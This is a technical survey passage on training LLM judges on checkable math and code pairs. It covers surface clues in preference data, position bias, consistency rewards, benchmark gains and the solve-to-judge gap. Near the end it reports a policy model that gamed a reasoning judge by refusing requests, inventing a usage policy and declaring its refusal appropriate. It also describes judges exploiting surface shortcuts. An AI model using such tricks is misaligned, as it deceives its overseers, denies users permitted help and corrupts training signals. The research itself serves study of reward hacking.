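Evidence on hedging is weaker. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), wrong attempts at a set of abstract puzzles contained about 0.4 more hedging expressions per 1,000 characters than correct ones, after adjusting for length. The difference was not statistically significant in a second set of tasks, and neither set consisted of math or code problems.

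*RM-R1* found a much stronger clue in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular collection of preference pairs. In the pairs from one source, magpie_ultra, the rejected responses consistently contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and the chosen ones did not. The rejected responses also tended to run over several turns, while the chosen ones had only one. Perhaps the generator sometimes failed to stop and continued the conversation by itself.

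This source made up about 30% of the collection and consisted mostly of math and code. A judge that looked only for the marker could get all of these pairs right and guess half of the others correctly, for an overall accuracy of 65%. The team removed the entire source, which also removed much of the collection's math and code.

### Removing clues and what it costs

| Control | Clues it addresses | Cost |
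|---|---|---|
| Take both solutions from one generator | Style of a weaker generator | Loses problems that one model always solves and another always fails |
| Match lengths | Length | Discards many pairs and changes the mix of errors |
| Discard solutions that are cut off or have no final answer | Cut-off endings, missing answers | Leaves fewer wrong solutions |
| Discard code that does not parse | Syntax errors | Almost none |
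| Strip comments from code | Notes about bugs, commenting habits | Removes explanations that help a reader follow the code |
| Remove the generator's hidden draft | Much of the length gap, probably much of the hedging | Hides where the reasoning first went wrong |

Filtered pairs don't train a judge to reject unfinished solutions or broken code. This matters little, because a simple program can reject them before they reach the judge.

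Length takes more work. A team can balance it by discarding pairs until the shorter solution is correct exactly half the time. If the shorter one is correct in 7,500 of 10,000 pairs, the team keeps all 2,500 pairs in which the longer one is correct, plus 2,500 of the others, and loses half the set. In general, if the shorter solution is correct in a share q of pairs (with q above one half), then

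share of pairs kept = 2(1 − q)

At q = 0.9, only 20% of the pairs remain. The balance also has to hold within each subject. If the shorter solution is usually correct in math and the longer one in code, the shorter solution can be correct in 50% of all pairs while length still reveals the label within each subject.

Matching is stricter because it pairs solutions of nearly equal length, leaving little length difference to exploit. Xu and colleagues did this for their benchmark but describe no such step for J4R's training pairs. Matching can bias which errors are included. A solution that goes wrong by trying one failed approach after another will be long and may have no correct counterpart of similar length, so this kind of failure rarely appears in the pairs.

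Another option is to keep all the pairs and correct for clues during training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures features such as length, vocabulary variety and flattery in both responses, and builds them into a reward model's training objective. However, this method covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

### Auditing the finished pairs

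A team can test for remaining clues by trying to predict the labels without the information needed to check the work:

1. Split the pairs by problem, so that no problem appears in both the training and the test part.
2. Count how often the shorter solution is the correct one.
3. Train a simple classifier on counts of features such as list items, bold text, hedging words and code comments.
4. Train a small language model on the text of both solutions, without the problem.
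5. Compare each accuracy with 50%, overall and for each subject and generator.

With 1,000 test pairs, random guessing gives an accuracy between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so a result of 60% almost certainly reflects a real clue. That result is also a baseline for the judge, since a training reward of 0.8 is less impressive if the length rule alone earns 0.7.

A high score in the fourth step is harder to interpret, because a capable model could beat 50% by checking the work, which is what the judge should do. If a solution says that 3 × 6 = 19, a model can detect the mistake without knowing that the problem is about Nora's pens. Many solutions also restate the problem. A model too weak to do the arithmetic makes a better auditor, and replacing all the numbers with a placeholder also helps.

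A low score does not prove that a dataset is free of surface clues. *UNMASK* (2026) introduced a program that searches for simple features that predict labels, and applied it to RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. In most subsets, the program found clues such as length thresholds, numbers of list items and formatting marks. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. As the paper notes, this subset may have no surface clues, or it may have some that the program cannot express.

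Cao and colleagues introduced a strong surface clue when they sampled pairs from RM-Bench. The benchmark contains each response in several styles, and their sample paired correct responses in a plain style with incorrect ones in a longer, more heavily formatted style. They then fitted weights to predict the label from a model's attribute judgments. For several models, the predictions on new RM-Bench pairs were almost perfect, which the team links to the difference in style.

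Neither Whitehouse and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report an audit of this kind for their training pairs, so it is unclear how much of the reward J1 and J4R received in training came from surface clues.

### The order of the two solutions

Presentation order is the only clue that a team fully controls. If the correct solution comes first in half the pairs, position doesn't predict which solution is correct. But a language model may already favor one position before training, and balanced data does little to correct this. A judge that picks the first solution whenever it is unsure earns an average of 0.5 on those pairs, the same as picking at random, so the verdict reward doesn't discourage the bias.

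Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals when its verdict depends on the order. On PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with checkable answers, J1-Llama-70B was right on 72.9% of pairs in one order and 72.3% in the other. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, was only 61.2%. Its verdict changed with the order on 21.9% of pairs, and it was wrong in both orders on most of the rest. The usual single-order score of 72.9% counts about half of the pairs with changed verdicts as correct.

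If a judge's verdict changes when the two solutions swap places, the judge has picked the same position both times. It may favor that position, or its verdicts may just be unsteady. An unsteady judge would pick the first position twice about as often as the second, so only a lopsided split between these two cases points to a real preference.

Some judges are much more sensitive to order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B on the part of PPE that covers exact instructions. Its accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, an average of 52.7%, which is barely better than guessing. For one version of RM-R1-7B, changing the order lowered accuracy on another instruction-following test from 81.8% to 69.9%.

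Xu and colleagues found that 11 judges changed their verdicts far more often on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult reasoning pairs, than on three tests without hard reasoning. They take this as a sign that judges guess when the work is hard to check.

A judge's position bias can also harm models trained with that judge. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a judge compared pairs of generated pictures to provide rewards for training an image generator. When the judge saw each pair in only one order, the first picture won 62.5% of comparisons. The generator trained on these single-order rewards scored 3.84 points lower than one trained on rewards from both orders. The paper describes this gap as consistent with position bias, but not proven to be caused by it.

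The simplest protection is to run the judge twice and accept only verdicts that agree. J1-Llama-70B gave the same verdict both times on 78.1% of pairs and the correct verdict both times on 61.2%, so about 78% of its consistent verdicts were right. Running the judge twice doubles the compute needed for judging, and here it leaves more than a fifth of the pairs undecided. J1 and J4R instead try to make the judge more consistent.

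#### J1's consistency reward

The prompt for J1 tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, but Whitehouse and colleagues did not rely on this alone. Because J1 trains on both orders of a pair together, they could also test a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge reaches the correct verdict in both. If it is right with probability p₁ in one order and p₂ in the other, and the two judgments are independent, the expected consistency reward is p₁ × p₂. It separates strategies that the verdict reward treats alike:

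| Judge's strategy | Average verdict reward | Average consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the correct solution | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always names the first solution | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always names the shorter solution, correct in 75% of pairs | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A judge that favors a position now scores worse than one that guesses. The last row shows that the reward does not protect against other clues. The shorter solution stays shorter when the order changes, so a judge that always picks it can be perfectly consistent without checking either solution.

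*MJ1* (2026), a later judge for images and text, adopts the same idea. To calculate the reward, it copies each judgment and, in the copy, swaps the two responses and the references to them in the judge's reasoning.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared three versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge with the model it started from. The first four columns of numbers are for PPE Correctness:

| Training | Right, order 1 | Right, order 2 | Right in both | Verdict changes | Right in both, JudgeBench |
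|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.3% | 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| Each pair in both orders | 59.2% | 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% |
| Both orders and consistency reward | 58.4% | 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% |

Including both orders barely changed consistency on PPE, although it helped on the much smaller JudgeBench. The consistency reward reduced verdict changes on PPE by eight percentage points and raised position-consistent accuracy by almost five. But accuracy averaged over the two orders went from 58.8% to 58.3%, so the judge became more consistent without getting better at recognizing the correct response. The paper's main scores for the 8B judge match the version without the consistency reward.

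A judge can also avoid order effects by scoring each solution separately, although it can then give both the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge from the same pairs, with a reward of 1 if the correct solution scored higher. The 70B version ranked the correct response higher in 65.0% of PPE pairs and tied in 13.7%. Counting ties as half right gives 71.9%, close to the two-response judge's average of 72.6%. Averaging 32 scores for each response raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 65.0% to 74.8% and reduced the number of ties.

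#### EIS-GRPO, J4R's joint comparison of both orders

Xu and colleagues left the verdict reward unchanged and modified how GRPO calculates advantages. In ordinary GRPO, each order of a pair forms its own group, so training never compares judgments of one order with judgments of the other. Their method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), treats the two orders as versions of the same task. J4R makes 16 judgments in each order and gives each one the advantage

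A = (R − mean of all 32 rewards) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of the 16 in its order) / (standard deviation of those 16)

The first term compares the judgment with both orders together, and the second is the ordinary GRPO advantage within its own order. Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 judgments when the correct solution comes first, and in 4 of 16 when it comes second. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the advantages are:

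| Judgment | Joint term | Own-order term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, correct solution first | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, correct solution first | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Right, correct solution second | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Wrong, correct solution second | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The joint term matters most when the judge always picks the same position. If it always names the first solution, all 16 judgments are right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. Rewards within each order are then identical, so ordinary GRPO provides no signal. The joint term still gives +1 to the right verdicts and −1 to the wrong ones, so training pushes against naming the first solution when the second is correct.

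Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter judge in several ways and tested it on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own benchmark of 1,483 pairs. "Average" approximates accuracy over both orders, calculated here as the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share whose verdict changed with the order.

| Training | JudgeBench: right in both | Same choice in both | Average | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both | Same choice in both | Average |
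|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 68.9% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 68.6% | 53.4% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, balanced | 52.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 75.5% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7% | 77.7% | 62.9% | 42.0% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| Joint term only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 64.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% | 53.7% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 80.5% | 54.8% |

EIS-GRPO did best on every measure. It took as long to train as GRPO on balanced data and half as long as GRPO with both orders as separate examples. It beat GRPO on balanced data by about 17 pairs on JudgeBench and about 55 on ReasoningJudgeBench.

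Most of the improvement over the starting judge came from verdicts that stayed the same when the order of each pair was swapped. Position-consistent accuracy rose by more than seven points on each benchmark, but average accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points. A user who requires the verdicts in both orders to agree would therefore get a usable verdict much more often, but would notice little difference when showing the judge each pair only once.

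Training with the joint term alone barely changed the judge. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the term giving too little credit to correct verdicts in the order where the judge is weak. In the example above, such a verdict gets +1.00 instead of the +1.73 it would get under ordinary GRPO. That difference could slow learning but seems unlikely to prevent it, so the explanation may be incomplete.

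Group size also made a large difference. EIS-GRPO scored only about 41% on ReasoningJudgeBench with 16 or 24 judgments per pair in total, no better than ordinary GRPO on balanced data with 32. It scored 45.0% with 32 judgments and 44.7% with 64. The sudden jump between 24 and 32 could partly be chance, and repeated training runs would show how much of EIS-GRPO's lead is reliable.

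## How much judges improve when trained on these pairs

A judge can earn a high reward in training by exploiting clues in its training pairs, so developers measure progress on separate benchmarks. The important measure is the gain over the same model before training, because much of a high final score may come from the starting model.

### The benchmarks and their pairs

| Benchmark | Size | Where the pairs come from | Score for guessing |
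|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | about 12,700 pairs | Several models' answers to five tests that a program can grade | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Correct and incorrect attempts by GPT-4o at hard questions | 25% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 1,483 pairs | The same method with other sources, including logic and olympiad problems | 25% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | Three good and three bad responses to each prompt, in different styles | 50% |
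| RewardBench | about 3,000 pairs | Chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning questions | 50% |

A judge that guesses scores 25% on two of these because it must pick the right solution in both orders. JudgeBench has another 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), but the results below use only the GPT-4o pairs. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more impressive style, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* explains.

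The first three benchmarks label solutions much as the training sets do, with reference answers, unit tests or other fixed rules. They therefore test the right skill, but they can share the training data's flaws. A judge that has learned which answer formats a matcher rejects will also do well on a benchmark built with a similar matcher. The training sets and benchmarks also share some sources. J1, J4R and PPE all use problems from MATH, and J4R and ReasoningJudgeBench both use problems from ReClor. Even when the problems are different, such a test provides little evidence of how well a judge handles unfamiliar kinds of work.

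### J1: large gains on math, smaller ones on code

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on about 5,000 MATH pairs and 17,000 chat pairs. The table shows accuracy on PPE Correctness before and after training, with the two responses in each pair presented in one random order.

| Part of PPE | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 62.9 → 70.0 | 73.1 → 86.0 | 85.2 → 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56.3 → 65.6 | 72.1 → 79.0 | 75.6 → 82.2 |
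| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.4 → 53.2 | 61.2 → 65.9 | 53.6 → 65.2 |
| MBPP-Plus (Python programs) | 50.1 → 53.1 | 59.6 → 66.0 | 55.9 → 65.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 52.8 → 54.0 | 62.3 → 67.3 | 62.0 → 66.8 |
| All five | 54.7 → 59.2 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 66.5 → 74.6 |

Training removed about half of the two larger models' errors on MATH. Both models also improved on code, by 6.4 and 9.4 points, although none of their training pairs had been labeled by unit tests. The 8B judge's accuracy stayed close to chance on science, code and exact instructions.

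These gains could come from better checking or from a simpler habit of preferring the less verbose response. By the estimate in the previous section, a judge with that habit would be right about 65% of the time on PPE. Training on MATH pairs could teach the habit, which would then help on the other parts as well.

The other half of PPE is human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Whitehouse and colleagues report one combined score for both halves, which implies that the 70B judge's agreement with people stayed at about 66%. Most of J1's training pairs were chat pairs, yet the 70B judge improved only on questions with right or wrong answers. The 8B judge did improve on human preferences, from roughly 57% to 60%.

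Gains on the other benchmarks depended on the starting model. The 70B judge rose from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench and from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench. Qwen3-32B already wrote long reasoning before any judge training. Its best J1 version raised the score only from 70.8% to 71.4% on JudgeBench, or two more pairs judged correctly, and from 88.1% to 90.3% on RM-Bench. The team used RewardBench to choose which version of each judge to keep, so its scores are probably slightly inflated.

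The training method also mattered. EvalPlanner was trained on nearly the same pairs with DPO. Its 70B version scored 70.2% on PPE Correctness, 2.7 points below J1, and its 8B version scored 52.8%, lower than the untrained Llama model.

### J4R: training on checkable pairs alone

J4R, trained only on MATH and ReClor pairs, is a more direct test. Xu and colleagues trained one version from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and another from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model. These scores count a pair only if the judge was right in both orders:

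| Test | From CompassJudger | From Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, MATH | 57.3 → 64.4 | 48.6 → 60.4 |
| PPE, MBPP-Plus | 33.9 → 37.7 | 32.5 → 29.2 |
| JudgeBench, math | 73.2 → 71.4 | 44.6 → 62.5 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 45.5 → 55.2 | 35.1 → 51.3 |
| JudgeBench, code | 38.1 → 50.0 | 35.7 → 42.9 |
| JudgeBench, all | 49.1 → 56.9 | 38.9 → 52.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, math | 50.4 → 61.2 | 33.9 → 59.6 |
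| ReasoningJudgeBench, everyday reasoning | 32.6 → 36.9 | 29.9 → 31.4 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, all | 37.7 → 45.0 | 30.2 → 41.7 |

The 50.0 for code corrects the published table, which repeats the overall JudgeBench average in that cell. The other scores imply that the judge got 21 of 42 code pairs right, up from 16.

Both versions improved on most tests, including on knowledge questions that neither MATH nor ReClor covers. The evidence on code is mixed. The Qwen version judged three more code pairs correctly on JudgeBench but got worse on MBPP-Plus, which has far more pairs. It improved least on everyday reasoning, which covers common sense and cause and effect.

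As shown earlier, the CompassJudger version's gains came mostly from steadier verdicts when the order changed.

Xu and colleagues also trained the judge on Llama-3.1-70B's judgments of the same pairs, using ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. JudgeBench accuracy fell from 49.1% to 42.9% with fine-tuning and to 46.6% with DPO. They suggest that copying another model's reasoning moves the judge away from its own way of writing and limits it to the teacher's ability. The training method can therefore cancel the benefit of good pairs.

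### FARE: more data, and a comparison with GPT-5

Xu and colleagues avoided both problems without reinforcement learning by fine-tuning each FARE judge on its own correct judgments, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, and FARE-8B started from the base version of Qwen3-8B after a short round of fine-tuning ("8B start" below).

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | 8B start | FARE-8B | GPT-5 |
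|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.4 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 50.5 | 57.1 | 40.6 | 51.1 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | 89.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 93.8 |

FARE-20B gained 4.9 and 6.5 points on the two benchmarks that require judging each pair in both orders, but only 2.7 and 0.6 points on the two that use one order. This fits the pattern in J4R. On average across the pair benchmarks, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 77.8% to 82.9%.

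FARE-8B looks less impressive compared with the ordinary chat version of Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% on PPE Correctness and 79.9% on RM-Bench without judge training. FARE-8B beat the chat version on the other two benchmarks.

GPT-5, a general model only prompted to judge, leads FARE-20B by more than 20 points on both JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench. The comparison favors GPT-5 because it used medium reasoning effort while gpt-oss-20B used low effort. Still, starting with a stronger model can improve judging much more than judge training does. The trained judges' main practical advantage is that they are small enough to judge large numbers of solutions with little compute.

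### RRM and judges that skip the reasoning

The *Reward Reasoning Model* team trained a second judge called DirectJudge from the same data and the same starting models as RRM, but it names the better response without writing any reasoning. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Questions | DirectJudge-7B | RRM-7B | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
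| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Difficult chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| All | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Written reasoning helped a lot on the math and code questions and hardly at all elsewhere. DirectJudge-7B was better than RRM on safety, and DirectJudge-32B was better on both kinds of chat. RewardBench's math questions contain a formatting clue, but either judge could have used it, so it does not obviously explain RRM's lead.

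FARE complicates this result. When Xu and colleagues had FARE-8B give a verdict without an explanation, its accuracy rose from 55.7% to 60.0% on JudgeBench and from 63.8% to 64.9% on PPE Correctness. FARE-20B lost 5.5 points on PPE Correctness under the same condition. Both judges were also trained on verdicts without explanations, so the smaller one may reason too poorly for its explanations to help.

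### How much of the gain comes from the checkable pairs?

A judge's high math score may not come from training on these pairs. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a training mixture for RRM-7B without the answer-checked pairs, yet RRM-7B scored 88.0% on the MATH part of PPE. J1-Llama-70B, which is ten times larger and did train on MATH pairs, scored 86.0%. RRM-7B most likely did well because it started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to solve math problems through long reasoning. Its preference data also included some math, although no program had checked it.

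Sun and colleagues compared RRM-7B with the model it was trained from. Training raised the model's score on PPE Correctness from 61.0% to 64.6% and on RewardBench from 75.1% to 82.2%, but its agreement with human preferences fell from 59.8% to 58.8%. So ordinary preference data can also improve judgments of correctness, at least for a model that already reasons well.

When Sun and colleagues trained S2J on math pairs alone, its score on PPE Correctness rose from 56.7% to 62.8%, but its agreement with human preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding checked knowledge questions and human-labeled pairs raised correctness to 65.5% and agreement to 64.3%. Math pairs therefore provided about two thirds of the gain in correctness, and the human labels more than reversed the drop in agreement. S2J is also rewarded for solving the problem itself, so the result may not hold for judges rewarded only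 for their verdicts.

The J4R results on open-ended work depend on the starting judge:

| Test | From CompassJudger | From Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HHH (helpfulness and safety) | 83.3 → 77.8 | 72.4 → 76.5 |
| LFQA (long answers to open questions) | 70.0 → 67.7 | 50.8 → 62.7 |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 64.2 → 66.9 | 51.8 → 60.8 |

CompassJudger was already good at judging chat, and training on math and logic pairs made it worse at this. Qwen2.5 had not been specialized for judging, and it improved on all three tests. It probably learned general habits, such as comparing both responses before deciding, that would help with almost any pair. Teams that want one judge for all kinds of tasks have good reason to mix in chat pairs, even if those pairs add little to accuracy on math.

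### Transfer between math and code

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on transfer. It used reinforcement learning to train two versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick a correct solution from a list, one using only math solutions labeled by an answer matcher and the other using only programs labeled by unit tests. Each list held up to 16 solutions by the same small model, with at least one correct and no more than half correct.

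At test time, the selectors chose among eight solutions to each problem. The math rows show averages across three competitions with 30 problems each, and the code rows come from LiveCodeBench.

| Test and author of the solutions | Random pick | Untrained selector | Trained on math | Trained on code | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 42.6 | 61.1 |
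| Math, Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 66.0 | 73.5 | 67.6 | 77.8 |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 33.5 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 55.6 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 67.0 |

Math training helped a lot on math but only a little on code, where code training helped slightly more. When choosing among the small model's programs, the code-trained selector captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement over random picks. Code training improved math results by about five points with the small model's solutions and less than two with the larger model's.

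Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that unit tests give noisier labels than answer matching, and that programs are harder to compare because a judge must consider edge cases and running time. Both explanations are plausible, but the two training runs were also not quite equal, since the math selector was trained with 16 judgments per problem and the code selector with only eight.

The selectors were trained only on the 1.7B model's solutions, yet the math-trained one also improved selection among the 8B model's solutions by 7.5 points. This is encouraging for teams whose training pairs come from weaker generators. It does not show that the 1.7B model's solutions are as good for training as the 8B model's, since nobody trained a selector on the latter for comparison.

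Transfer from code looks stronger in a model that outputs only a score. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler only on programs and compared it on RM-Bench with the Skywork model they started from. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.9% on code, from 75.0% to 79.9% on math and from 80.6% to 83.0% on chat. The Skywork model had already learned from math and chat preferences, so code training may have improved existing skills rather than creating new ones.

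Training on test-labeled pairs of programs also helped FARE-20B with a different task, choosing the better of two test cases. Extra training on AceCoder pairs raised its accuracy on this task by 10.5 points, after the earlier FARE training had added 11.7 points over gpt-oss-20B.

Training a model to judge solutions can also improve the solutions it writes. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO to rank programs became better at writing correct ones. Fine-tuning on a larger model's perfect rankings did not produce the same improvement. Rewarding the model for ranking the whole list improved its own programs more than rewarding it for selecting one good program.

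### Judges from 2026

Newer judges score much higher, but their training data make it hard to attribute the gains to checkable pairs. The judge described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. It also scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, above the 84.9% that the FARE team measured for GPT-5, although the two teams may have used different settings. Its new training set consisted of pairs in four Indian languages, which a model labeled.

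Its JudgeBench score also depended on the output limit. At 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell to 83.7% because some judgments ended before the verdict. That drop is nearly as large as FARE-20B's gain from all its training, so comparisons between judges need to use the same limit.

The *RightDiff* team fine-tunes its judge on 50,000 comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning only on 5,000 pairs that the judge gets right in two to six of eight judgments. *Judging the Justification* (2026) starts with human-labeled pairs and adds comparisons between two judgments with the right verdict but reasons of different quality. This raised position-consistent accuracy by up to 6.2 points over training on verdicts alone.

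### Selecting solutions

A judge can also pick the best of many solutions to a new problem. RRM does this with a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n solutions. Given 32 solutions to each MATH problem in PPE, RRM-32B picked a correct one 89.8% of the time, RRM-7B 82.0%, and GPT-4o 56.9%.

FARE has a direct comparison with its starting model. Both judges explained their choices among ten solutions:

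| Problems and author of the solutions | Single attempt | gpt-oss-20B selects | FARE-20B selects | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.0 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7 | 39.3 | 41.2 | 56.8 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 60.2 |

FARE-20B came close to perfect selection on MATH, a far bigger improvement than one would expect from its 2.7-point gain on PPE. This may be because MATH was among its training sources, and because more consistent verdicts may matter more when a ranking combines many comparisons. On code, it gained only one or two points over gpt-oss-20B.

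Using a small judge can give worse results than taking the generator's single attempt. This happened with FARE-8B in five of 24 combinations of benchmark and generator, all with generators of 32 billion parameters or more.

### Supplying rewards

The most demanding use of a judge is to train another model on its verdicts. The RRM team had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each question. The judge, RRM-32B, compared each answer with four random others without seeing a reference answer, and the team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. As the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model with these ratings as rewards, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily.

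In a second experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on preference labels from three judges. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o, 53.8 with RRM-7B and 55.4 with RRM-32B. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and RRM-32B overlap, so the result shows that RRM's labels were useful but not that they were clearly better than GPT-4o's.

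FARE also worked as an answer matcher. A Qwen model trained with FARE-20B as the matcher averaged 45.2% on six benchmarks, a relative improvement of 14.1% over training with string matching and 9.4% over training with general-verifier. Matching is much easier than deciding which of two solutions is correct, because the judge has the reference answer.

A judge's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well it will provide rewards for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* cites a strong correlation between PPE scores and the results of later training. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that judges with and without written reasoning could have similar scores but very different effects on the models trained with them. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges soon got high scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the model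 that had labeled the judges' training data, kept falling. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also reports that changing how a judge works can affect its accuracy and its usefulness differently.

Models trained with reasoning judges received high ratings from gpt-oss-120b, partly by deceiving it. One Llama-3.1-8B model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that banned it, and declare the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. Training judges on math and code pairs probably wouldn't help them detect this trick, because the rejected solutions in those pairs contain ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to manipulate a judge.

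The Indian-language judge saw only final answers, so the reward did not depend on the reasoning behind them. When training favored the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept improving. Using program-checked rewards for 30% of the prompts did not correct the training.

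## Whether trained judges check the reasoning

A judge can become more accurate without reading solutions more carefully. The verdict reward depends only on which solution the judge names, and there are several ways to arrive at the right name. In the pair about Nora's pens, where Solution A is correct, there are at least three:

| How the judge decides | What it does with Nora's pair | When this fails |
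|---|---|---|
| Surface clues | Prefers A because it looks tidier | The clue points to the wrong solution |
| Comparing answers | Works out that 22 pens are left and picks the solution that ends in 22 | The judge cannot solve the problem |
| Checking steps | Notices that B adds where it should multiply | The judge overlooks the error |

All three earn a reward of 1, but the difference between them matters when the judge evaluates work that a program cannot grade. A proof or a long report has no final answer to compare, so a judge that has only learned to compare answers may rely on superficial features instead.

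### Why the labels never require a check of the steps

Unless the answer matcher makes a mistake, the two solutions in an answer-matched pair have different final answers. A judge that has the right answer can pick the correct solution by reading only the last line of each.

Suppose a judge solves a problem correctly with probability p and then picks the solution with the same answer. If its own answer is wrong, it matches the rejected solution with probability q, and the judge picks that one. If its answer matches neither solution, it guesses. Then

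accuracy = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the judge is right 87% of the time without checking any steps. Checking them could still earn it more reward on problems it cannot solve, but errors in solutions to those problems are probably the hardest to find. The judge can even lose reward by checking carefully, because some chosen solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

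Programs have no final answer, so a judge of code cannot take the shortcut of checking only that. It has to trace each program on some input or compare the program with one it would have written itself. This may be one reason judges have improved less on code than on math.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) shows that small general-purpose models can often judge math solutions better by looking only at the final answer than by reasoning first. Each model received a problem, the reference solution or answer, and one attempted solution, and had to say whether the attempt was correct. In one setting, the model was told to look only at the final answer and had ten tokens for its verdict. In the other, it could reason for up to 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 models that could work in both settings, eight judged math better with the quick verdict, typically by 2 to 7 points. On general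 questions, eight of the 13 did better when they reasoned. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

These models had the reference, which a judge normally lacks, and had not been trained on preference pairs. But the best of them agreed with 92% to 97% of the math labels, so a judge can reproduce nearly all labels of this kind while ignoring the reasoning.

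### Judges that fail on problems they can solve

Comparing answers should at least work whenever the judge can solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that it often does not. They call the failure the solve-to-judge gap and define it as a conditional probability:

gap = P(wrong verdict | the model can solve the problem)

On PPE, popular models used as judges had gaps between 14.9% and 35.2%. Random verdicts would give a gap of 50%. When the prompt included the right answer, accuracy was about 95% for all the models, regardless of how well they could solve problems. They could evidently compare two solutions against a known answer, but they often failed to work out that answer while judging and rely on it.

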